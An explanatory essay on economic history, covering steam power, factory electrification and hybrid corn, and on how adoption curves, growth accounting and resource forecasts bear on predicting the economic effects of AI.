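# Historical precedents for the AI transition, and why user numbers and resources may fail to forecast it

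## What a technological transition is and how its spread is measured

A technological transition is the period between a new technology's first sale and the point at which producers have organised their work around it. Steam power, factory electricity, the computer and the internet each went through one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now in such a transition, and forecasters disagree about whether the earlier cases can help predict how long this one will last.

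Those who expect AI to follow the timetable of earlier technologies class it with steam and electricity. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that electricity brought its largest gains by making other industries more productive, and suggests that AI can do the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects that, if computing is a guide, AI will raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, though firms will still need new ways of working before they get the full benefit.

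Others don't think the timetable of any earlier transition applies to AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*. According to the statement, AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" if it becomes radically more powerful within ten years. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers and an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

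### General-purpose technologies

The comparison of AI with steam and electricity rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s. According to Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, they gave it two key features. These are generality of purpose and "innovation complementarity", which means that improvements in the technology make research and development more productive in the industries that use it. For example, electric motors lowered factories' energy costs and also let engineers design better factories.

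Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed a fuller test in 1998. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list its four criteria: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, potential for use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with existing or future technologies. The three economists later expanded the test to six characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, mainly by adding that the technology has no close substitutes and that it starts out crude, often with few uses.

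Many technologies meet these criteria. Lipsey and his co-authors counted the waterwheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, and also ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg added chemical engineering. David and Wright wrote that the concept seemed to be "getting out of hand", since history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some entries are branches of a more fundamental breakthrough, and they treated Ford's assembly line as a branch of electrification.

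The economic historian Alexander Field also criticized the category, arguing that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, whereas the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that any useful category has borderline cases. Their point about substitutes relies on the weakest of the six characteristics. Cave and colleagues reject the "no substitutes" rule outright because gas and electricity competed hard for the household market in the 1930s, and electricity is widely considered a general-purpose technology.

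The length of the list of general-purpose technologies matters to a forecaster because the list is the reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. A list limited to steam, electricity and computing contains only upheavals, while a longer one includes lasers. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, but Bekar and colleagues observe that lasers caused no comparable disruption because they fitted into the existing economy. For this reason, Bekar and colleagues define general-purpose technologies by their characteristics, not by their effects on the wider economy. They add that a slowdown or a surge in productivity was inevitable only in the first generation of formal models. The label "general-purpose technology" therefore indicates something about AI's range of uses but very little about its timetable.

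### One transition, several clocks

A technological transition involves five events that should be dated separately: the invention, the first sale, the spread to new users, the growth in how much each user relies on the technology, and the visible rise in productivity. Hybrid corn, though a far narrower technology than electricity, shows that many years can separate these events. Breeders had the double cross, the method behind commercial hybrid seed, by 1918, but substantial commercial use began only in the early 1930s, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Southern farmers adopted hybrids later because breeders had to develop separate ones for each locality, and good hybrids for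 the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

Farmers were cautious when they first tried hybrid seed. Most planted it on a small fraction of their corn acreage, and almost none planted it on all of it. The adoption rate, the share of people, households or firms that use a technology at all, was therefore higher than the share of land under hybrid seed. The land share also reflects intensity of use, or how much each adopter uses the technology. A similar measure for a tool used at work is the share of working hours in which people use it.

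Gaps between countries in adoption and in intensity of use can move in opposite directions. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied the spread of technologies over two centuries. They found that poor countries adopted new technologies with less and less delay behind rich ones, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. This widening gap in intensity accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. Counting only which countries had a technology would have shown poor countries catching up while incomes diverged. In earlier work on 15 technologies and 166 countries, Comin and Mestieri estimated that differences in intensity account for around 40% of the variation in income per head.

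Productivity gains come later still. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that the steam engine's gains came only after 1830. In American manufacturing, productivity grew slowly for about three decades before electrified factories helped to speed it up in the 1920s. Economists call the delay between first commercial use and a visible rise in productivity growth the productivity lag. Much of the lag is the time needed to make complementary changes, which are the new layouts, skills, procedures and products without which a technology yields little.

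Much of the dispute over AI arises because each side is measuring the speed of a different stage of the transition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: better models, products built on them, users learning to work with the products, and changes to organisations and laws. They expect the later stages to stay slow even if the models improve quickly, and say explicitly that a breakthrough tomorrow should not weaken their case. Evidence that organisations were changing within a few years would therefore refute them, but evidence of more capable AI would not be enough by itself.

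The measured length of a transition also depends on when it is taken to begin. Bekar and colleagues point out that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite start date, because it is a growing body of knowledge that no single machine embodies. The computer became one at some point between 1950, when it clearly did not qualify, and 1990, when it clearly did. One well-known comparison dates the era of electricity from 1894, although the practical dynamo goes back to 1867. Using the later date makes the transition 27 years shorter, so a claim that a technology "took forty years" means little without its start and end dates.

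### The S-curve and its missing ceiling

Plotted over time, the share of users usually traces an S: slow growth, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))),

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t0 the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to American states and crop districts, which reduced the differences between them to three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went and where it stopped.

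The growth rate r determines how long the middle of the process takes, from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The share reaches 10% of the ceiling when exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, and 90% when it equals 1/9. These two points lie ln 9 / r before and after t0, so the rise between them takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.4/r. That is nearly nine years when r is 0.5 a year, and 44 years when r is 0.1. The formula doesn't include the ceiling, so a product that ends up with 5% of households can take as long to make this rise as one that ends up with all of them.

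This is awkward for anyone forecasting from the early years. The logistic curve describes a process in which

growth in share = r × share × (1 − share/K).

While the share is small compared with K, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so growth is nearly exponential at rate r. Data from this stage therefore contain plenty of information about r but almost none about K. For example, two products that each start with 0.1% of the population and have r = 0.7 would both roughly double their users every year at first, even if one had a ceiling of 5% and the other of 100%.

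| Year | Share if the ceiling is 5% | Share if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.71% | 0.81% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 52% |

No ordinary survey could tell the two apart in year two, but by year ten one is a niche product and the other has reached half the population.

More precise data would help only if the true curve were known to be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Before that point, no one could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with infinitely many perfect observations. Something close to this can happen in a real market if the enthusiasts who buy first differ in kind from the majority, because their purchases then carry no information about what the majority will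 do. Fitting a logistic curve anyway will give an estimate of the ceiling, but with what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

Forecasts of this kind also tend to predict a slowdown too early and to leave the final level very uncertain. In the same study, when logistic curves were fitted to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived.

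Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling of an adoption curve from evidence other than the curve itself. For hybrid corn, that evidence was the economics of farming. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, so they added less grain per acre where harvests were poor. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Griliches could explain much of the difference from yields and the average farm's corn acreage, which an observer could have looked up beforehand. Even so, better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise the ceiling. The ceiling is harder to estimate for a general-purpose technology, because many of its eventual uses do not exist when the forecast is made.

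### What inputs explain and what they leave over

To measure the last clock, the one for productivity, economists use growth accounting. In its simplest form,

output growth = (capital's share of costs × growth of capital) + (labour's share of costs × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity.

Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined. Its growth is output growth minus the contributions of labour and capital, where each input's contribution is its share of costs times its growth. For example, an industry's output might grow by 4% a year. If capital makes up 30% of costs and grows by 5%, it contributes 1.5 percentage points. If labour makes up the other 70% and grows by 1%, it contributes 0.7 points. The remaining 1.8 points are growth in total factor productivity.

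A fast-growing technology can be hard to find in national statistics while its share of the economy is small. If a new kind of machine accounts for 0.5% of an economy's costs and its stock grows by 40% a year, it contributes 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Early on, the industries that used steam made up too small a part of the economy to lift overall growth.

The remainder in growth accounting includes better technology, better management and any error in measuring the inputs. David and Wright trace the American productivity surge of the 1920s both to electrification and to a labour market that had changed after mass immigration from Europe ended, two causes that growth accounting alone could not have separated.

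### Customers and resources as forecasting measures

Forecasters seldom have productivity figures in a technology's early years, but they do have figures for sales and supply. Two measures based on these recur from steam to AI. The first is the customer base, the number of users or buyers, taken as a sign of the technology's present or future importance. The second is resource availability, the supply of physical and financial inputs the technology needs, such as energy, chips, data and capital. For each historical case, one can ask what an observer at the time would have forecast from each measure.

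Both measures have some value. Customers are easy to count, they bring in the revenue that pays for improvements, and their number predicts some things well. Hybrid seed companies went first to the districts with the densest corn acreage, and Griliches found a rank correlation of 0.7 between market density and date of entry, or 0.9 without the Southeast. But this relationship uses the size of the potential market to predict where sellers will go first. It is harder to predict how far a technology will eventually spread from the number of customers it already has, because that number doesn't show where adoption will level off or how much each customer uses the product.

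Resources appeal to forecasters because they look like hard limits. Someone who knows the supply of fuel and how much each engine burns can work out how many engines can run, but only if the amount per engine and the supply worth extracting stay the same. Oil shows how such forecasts can fail. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since. They had abundant data and a sensible premise, that the ground holds a finite amount of oil and that extraction eventually costs too much. In 2021 Sandberg and colleagues compared the predictions with the record and found that those that had come due had fairly consistently failed, and that production had kept increasing.

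## Steam power and the Industrial Revolution

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam contributed most to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1870. Crafts put the lag at about 80 years in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), and dated the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention in the journal version (2004). Counted from 1769, the two figures roughly match the start and end of the 1850 to 1870 period.

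### Why steam took so long

Crafts used growth accounting to separate steam's contribution from that of other kinds of capital. Steam could raise output per worker by giving each worker more horsepower or by making that horsepower cheaper to supply. Between 1760 and 1800 steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income. The extra horsepower therefore added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker (0.1% of 4.3). Between 1850 and 1870 horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the income share was 1.2%, which gives 0.06 points. Including the falling cost of steam power roughly doubles both figures, and railways made a further contribution.

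| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year (Crafts).*

Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% to 5.2% a year in each of these periods. By around 1850, steam contributed many times more to productivity than it had in Watt's day because its share of the economy had grown. Someone who followed only the growth rate of steam power would have noticed little change at that time.

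That share stayed small for so long because early steam power was expensive. A Newcomen engine, the type before Watt's, burned 30 pounds of coal to do work for which Watt's engine needed 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. But high pressure needed better boilers, and it became economical in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

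Railways supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. A survey of steam's customers in 1800 could not have included them, because the first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830, sixty-one years after Watt's patent. By 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of a year's national output.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers, which are benefits of steam that nobody paid the engine's owner for, such as better factory layouts. Spillovers were probably negligible before 1850, because inventors first developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. They may have mattered more later, when smoother-running engines helped manufacturers concentrate production in large factories and cities, so including them would probably make the delay look longer. The estimates also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without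 steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

The British economy as a whole grew slowly by modern standards. Even in its strongest years, in the mid-nineteenth century, output rose by 2.3% a year (Rinehart 2026, *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*), about the same as the 2.2% the United States averaged between 2000 and 2025.

### Waterwheels, horses and the number of users

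For sixty years after Watt's patent, a count of users would have put steam behind its rivals. In 1800 British waterwheels supplied 120,000 horsepower and steam engines 35,000. Steam drew level only in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each. Water power kept growing and reached 230,000 horsepower in 1870, but by then steam had passed two million. From 1760 to 1870, water's share of British power fell from 82% to 10%, even though its total horsepower more than tripled.

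Draft horses are an even clearer case. Railways at first raised the demand for horses, even though they looked like a replacement for them, as officials remarked when commenting on the American census of 1860. The census counted about 4.3 million horses in 1850 and 6.2 million in 1860, while the country's railway mileage more than tripled. Trains took over long journeys, but they carried far more goods than wagons had, and only horses could cheaply move those goods to and from the station.

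An observer in 1860 who used the number of horses to forecast their future would have predicted growth, and would have been right for more than half a century. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at around 26 million in the late 1910s, then fell to about 3 million by 1960, because lorries and tractors could do the short trips and field work that steam locomotives could not. The earlier numbers contained no sign of this decline. To foresee it, an observer needed to know which tasks kept horses in demand and whether anyone was likely to build machines to do them.

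### Wages and the "method of invention"

Something similar happened to hand-loom weavers. As Kishtainy recounts from Friedrich Engels's description of industrial England, the spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which increased demand for cloth and raised weavers' wages. Later the power loom mechanized weaving itself, and hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days while their pay collapsed.

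The economic historian Robert Allen found that pay across the whole British workforce grew much more slowly than output between 1780 and 1840. His figures, set out in *The Digital Engels' Pause* (Machajewski, 2026), show that output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, while the rate of profit doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period "Engels' pause", and people worried about AI and wages now often cite it.

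Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concluded that the Industrial Revolution is not a template for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, while the population was growing fast. The share of profits in national income rose, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents, and labour's share changed little. Part of the gap between wage and productivity growth arose because manufactured goods became cheaper while workers spent much of their pay on other things. Allen, by contrast, holds that profits grew at the expense of both land and labour.

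Allen's figures are consistent with both explanations. Output rose 46% over sixty years, or only about 0.6% a year, so wages would have grown slowly even if they had kept pace with it. But if they had kept pace, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did, a large difference for people close to subsistence.

The dates also make it hard to blame the pause on steam. Most of the pause fell before 1830, when steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year or less to productivity growth, and it ended about when steam's contribution became substantial. If technology caused the pause, textile machinery is a more likely culprit, and much of that machinery first ran on water. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's study, describes a change in the kinds of work people did, with no massive fall in employment. Workers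 in a particular trade could still be ruined, as the weavers were.

Crafts thinks the most important product of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which made technological progress faster in the long run. Kishtainy describes this method as finding ways to get from scientific knowledge to useful products. Steam engine development shifted toward this method. Engineers had been raising steam pressures since early in the nineteenth century without a good theory of why this saved fuel. After 1850 the science of heat provided an explanation, and engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines. Crafts's figures for the whole economy show no growth in total factor productivity between 1760 and 1780, growth of 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and 0.75% a year between 1831 and 1873.

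A new method of invention is hard to detect from user numbers or resource use, because it has no customers and burns no fuel. Crafts suggests that AI could be such a method and bring about another industrial revolution, if it makes research more productive.

### Coal as a forecast

Coal is the obvious resource to test, since steam engines burned it and Britain had plenty. Allen argues that industrialisation began there largely because coal was cheap and labour was expensive, which made it profitable to invent and install machines that used more coal and less labour. The economic historian Joel Mokyr places more emphasis on Britain's unusual supply of skilled mechanics, who could build and improve the machines.

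*Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) describes research by Bruno Caprettini, Alex Trew and Hans-Joachim Voth that found evidence for both accounts. They needed a labour shortage with causes outside the local economy, and found one in the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, when the Royal Navy grew from about 16,000 sailors to 150,000. Its large warships could usually anchor only in water 10 to 15 metres deep, so recruiting parties took more men from places near deep water. They compared places equally close to the shore but at different distances from deep water, and counted the farm machines in newspaper advertisements for farm sales.

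Where the navy had taken more men, farms had more labour-saving machines, such as threshers, but not noticeably more machines of other kinds, such as turnip cutters. A one-standard-deviation increase in naval recruitment led to an increase of 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations in labour-saving machines, and the effect was larger where mechanical skills were more common. This is good evidence that expensive labour sped up mechanisation, but it comes from farm machinery and doesn't test the coal part of Allen's argument.

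Cheap coal clearly helped steam power spread, but high coal prices also helped improve the engines. Engineers pioneered high-pressure engines in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that saving fuel was worth the effort. The quantity of coal in the ground is also a poor predictor of when steam power would develop, since the coal had been there long before anyone built an engine.

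The best-known forecast from the coal supply came when steam was near its peak. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons noted that British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year. Consumption in 1861 was 83.6 million tons, so a century of such growth would bring it to

83.6 × 1.035^100 ≈ 2,607 million tons a year in 1961.

Long before that, Britain would have had to dig coal from much deeper and costlier mines. Over the 110 years to 1970 it would need more than 100 billion tons, but the best available estimate was that miners could reach about 83 billion. Jevons didn't expect Britain to use that much. He concluded that this kind of growth had to stop, probably within a century, and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper coal.

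Jevons argued that more efficient engines increase coal use rather than reduce it, because more people buy power when it is cheaper. The record supports him. Between 1800 and 1907, British steam horsepower grew about 276-fold, while the coal needed for a given amount of work fell only about sixfold.

He was also right that the growth in coal use would end. British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons and was under 200 million in 1961, less than a tenth of the extrapolated figure. Britain did lose its industrial lead, in part to the coal-rich United States. But he was wrong to tie the country's prosperity to its coal. He had considered petroleum and other energy sources as substitutes and dismissed them, yet Britain kept getting richer as oil, gas and nuclear power replaced much of the coal.

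### Does one acceleration make another likely?

People also use Britain's growth to argue about how much AI could speed up the world economy. Between 1252 and 1652, British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year. By 1850 the growth rate had risen roughly 15-fold to about 1.02%, where it stayed until 1913. Some people infer that another tenfold rise is possible. World output would then grow by 20 to 30% a year, which is how a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has defined the effect of "transformative" AI. Such a rate sounds absurd now, as lasting growth of 1% would have in 1700.

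Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the analogy is misleading. In 1700, ten times the usual growth rate was only 0.7%, and years that good were fairly common. People would have been surprised that the good years kept coming. Today, ten times the usual rate is 20% or more, and years like that are much rarer.

Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the normal variation in growth from one year to the next. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, the calculation amounts to

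(1.02 − 0.07) / σ(then) = (new rate − present rate) / σ(now),

or, rearranged,

new rate = present rate + 0.95 × σ(now) / σ(then).

Clancy estimates that today's richest economies would grow by about 2.8% a year, which is clearly faster than now but far below 20%.

Simple addition gives a similar result. American output per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years, according to Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, and adding Britain's 0.95 percentage points makes 2.95%. The disagreement is therefore over whether to add the historical change or multiply by it. Multiplying has a serious weakness because the starting rate was so close to zero that small changes in the estimate, or in the choice of dates, change the ratio enormously. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives growth of 0.13% a year for 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% for 1700 to 1870. Halperin's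 round figures for the long run are 0.01% before the Industrial Revolution and 1% from about 1870.

| Figures from | Before | After | Ratio | 2% × ratio | 2% + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadberry | 0.13% | 0.48% | 3.7 | 7.4% | 2.35% |
| Clancy | 0.07% | 1.02% | 14.6 | 29% | 2.95% |
| Halperin | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 200% | 2.99% |

A method that can give 7% or 200%, depending on whose estimates one uses, is unreliable for forecasting. Addition gives answers that vary less, but that alone doesn't make them right.

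Someone who defends the tenfold reading can fairly object to Clancy's yardstick. Before industrialisation, yearly growth varied largely because of harvests, disease and war, which have no obvious connection with how much a new technology can raise growth. If English weather had been steadier and yearly growth had varied half as much, with everything else the same, Clancy's method would predict a boost from AI twice as large, which is odd. Errors in the medieval figures make yearly growth look more variable than it was, which makes the predicted boost too small.

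A better defence looks at causes instead of the ratio. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that British growth took off because new technology let producers substitute away from land. Land had held the economy back until then, because adding workers and tools to a fixed amount of it brings diminishing gains. Labour is the equivalent limit now. If AI could do most work, firms could keep adding machines without running short of people to use them. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that a standard textbook model then produces explosive growth from seemingly innocuous assumptions.

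This defence is stronger, but it no longer supports the number ten. It uses Britain's history as an example of what can happen when an economy escapes its main constraint, so the size of the next acceleration has to be estimated from evidence about AI. The essay on substitution concedes that current data give little indication of how close AI is to replacing labour on that scale. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but still consider economic growth of 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth would require, among other things, fast automation across the whole economy and an end to heavy spending on things that machines can't fully produce.

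For Halperin, the choice depends on which stretch of history to trust. The last 150 years suggest growth of 2% a year, but over the past million years the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to about 35. Clancy doesn't rule out explosive growth either. In an earlier debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy put the chance of it at 10 to 20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios that cover most of the range between 2% and explosive growth. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), gives them as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. These rates are for total output, so growth per person would be slightly lower where the population is rising, and Clancy's 2.8% would fall between the first and second scenarios.

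## The electrification of factories, 1880s to 1930

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Productivity in American manufacturing surged only after 1919, about 36 years later. That lag is less than half the one Crafts found for steam, but engineers were already describing the best way to use motors in 1891. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which draws on engineering journals of the time, shows that factories used four arrangements for getting power to their machines, and that the first arrangement with an electric motor changed almost nothing on the factory floor.

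### Four ways to power a factory

In the oldest arrangement, direct drive, a single steam engine or waterwheel powered the whole building. It turned long metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes for the belts.

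The first electric arrangement replaced the engine with a motor and kept every shaft and belt. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way, with electricity from a dam upriver. Mills like this one could now use cheap water power from a distance. Small workshops also benefited, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal as a large one for the same work. But the layout, the building and the risk that the whole factory would stop did not change.

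With group drive, which spread during the 1890s, each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops. The short shafts could point in any direction, so in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company could build a factory with six wings at right angles to its main building. A broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. Managers could switch off idle groups, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25% less coal than with direct drive. Insurers lowered many firms' fire premiums because the walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts.

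Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the others. A broken motor stopped only its own machine. Cranes could carry materials through the space where the shafts had hung. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting, and more of them had a single storey. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. Growing firms could add departments without rehanging shafts, which was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Connecticut switched, according to a case study Devine cites.

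Savings on coal, which sellers of motors promised at first, were a small part of what unit drive was worth. Energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so using a quarter less of it would cut a factory's total costs by less than 1%. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25% rise would cut the cost of space, machinery and labour per item by a fifth. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

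Much of this testimony comes from electrical engineers and equipment makers, who had reasons to be enthusiastic and probably reported their best cases, so national figures are a better test.

### The surge after 1919

The table below draws on Devine's longer memo, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. It gives steam engines' and electric motors' shares of the total capacity for driving machines, and two measures of productivity.

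| Year | Steam engines | Electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

*American manufacturing. For both productivity measures, 1879 = 100. Steam engines that generated electricity do not count towards steam's share.*

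By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half the power in factories, yet output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years. Over the next ten years output rose by 64%, while capital grew by 8% and hours worked fell by 5%. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

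In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception was transport equipment, where growth had already been exceptionally fast in the decade when Ford's assembly line began. The economist Arnold Harberger compared growth that raises all industries together to yeast, and growth that springs up in scattered places to mushrooms. He found mostly mushrooms in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. David and Wright apply his comparison to the 1920s, when growth looks more like yeast, which suggests a common cause.

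Part of the rise in output per unit of capital occurred because factories began buying electricity instead of generating it, so the boilers and generators counted as the power companies' capital rather than the factories'. David and Wright's comparison of industry groups allows for this by counting purchased energy as an input, and it still shows the acceleration.

### Why the gains came so late

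*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing plants that were still serviceable. An owner had to compare the full price of a new factory with only the running costs of the old one. Many firms added motors to their existing equipment, but the mixture of old and new limited what the motors could do. Power companies had more success selling to firms that were building new plants, and high investment in the 1920s gave many firms the chance to do the same.

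Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Between 1914 and 1917, the prices charged by regional power companies began to fall substantially in real terms, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of motor capacity. Steam turbines and larger power stations had cut costs, but large stations needed customers over a wide area. Regulation of power companies largely moved from individual towns to the states, which made it easier for the companies to raise capital and run regional networks.

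Toolmakers also had to redesign the machines, which they had built with pulleys for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Operators also could not easily vary the speed of the cheapest motors, which ran on alternating current. This mattered less once factories had more specialised machines, each doing the same work day after day.

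Expense was a reason to keep group drive, even for manufacturers who saw the advantages of unit drive. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a single motor could be sized for their average load plus a margin. Separate motors had to meet each machine's maximum, and their combined capacity was often five to seven times as large. The extra expense of unit drive paid off mainly when a firm also reorganised its work. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

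### Wages, and how much electricity explains

David and Wright's second cause of the surge was a change in the labor market that had little to do with electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The First World War interrupted this flow, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and fewer workers changed jobs.

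Industries where output per hour grew faster also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. If employers had merely bought machines to replace expensive workers, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. David and Wright infer that the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. Materials moved through an electrified plant quickly and continuously, so disruptions cost more and reliable, long-serving workers were more valuable. Unit drive also gave individual workers more room to specialise and use their judgement.

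Britain had a similar jump in real wages between 1913 and 1924, and its factories were electrifying too, but its productivity gains were much smaller. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before the war and 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think American firms did better partly because they had long experience of high wages and could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s. Still, motors and higher wages probably would not produce growth of 5% a year wherever they coincided.

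Later research gives electricity a smaller role than David and Wright did. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) made new productivity estimates that better account for workers' rising education. They found that in the 1920s, but not the 1930s, productivity accelerated more in industries where motor capacity per hour of labour grew faster. In the 1920s, productivity in the private economy grew 1.63% a year, and electricity contributed about 0.23 percentage points of that, or about 14%, including the indirect benefits to factories that used it.

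That estimate may be too low, because the motors in the test were "secondary" motors, which ran on electricity generated in the factory. These made up only 36% of motor capacity by 1929, according to Devine's figures. Their capacity grew by about 6% a year in the 1920s, compared with 9% for motors running on purchased power. Secondary motors were also larger on average, which suggests that more of them drove groups of machines. The test could therefore have missed much of the effect of unit drive.

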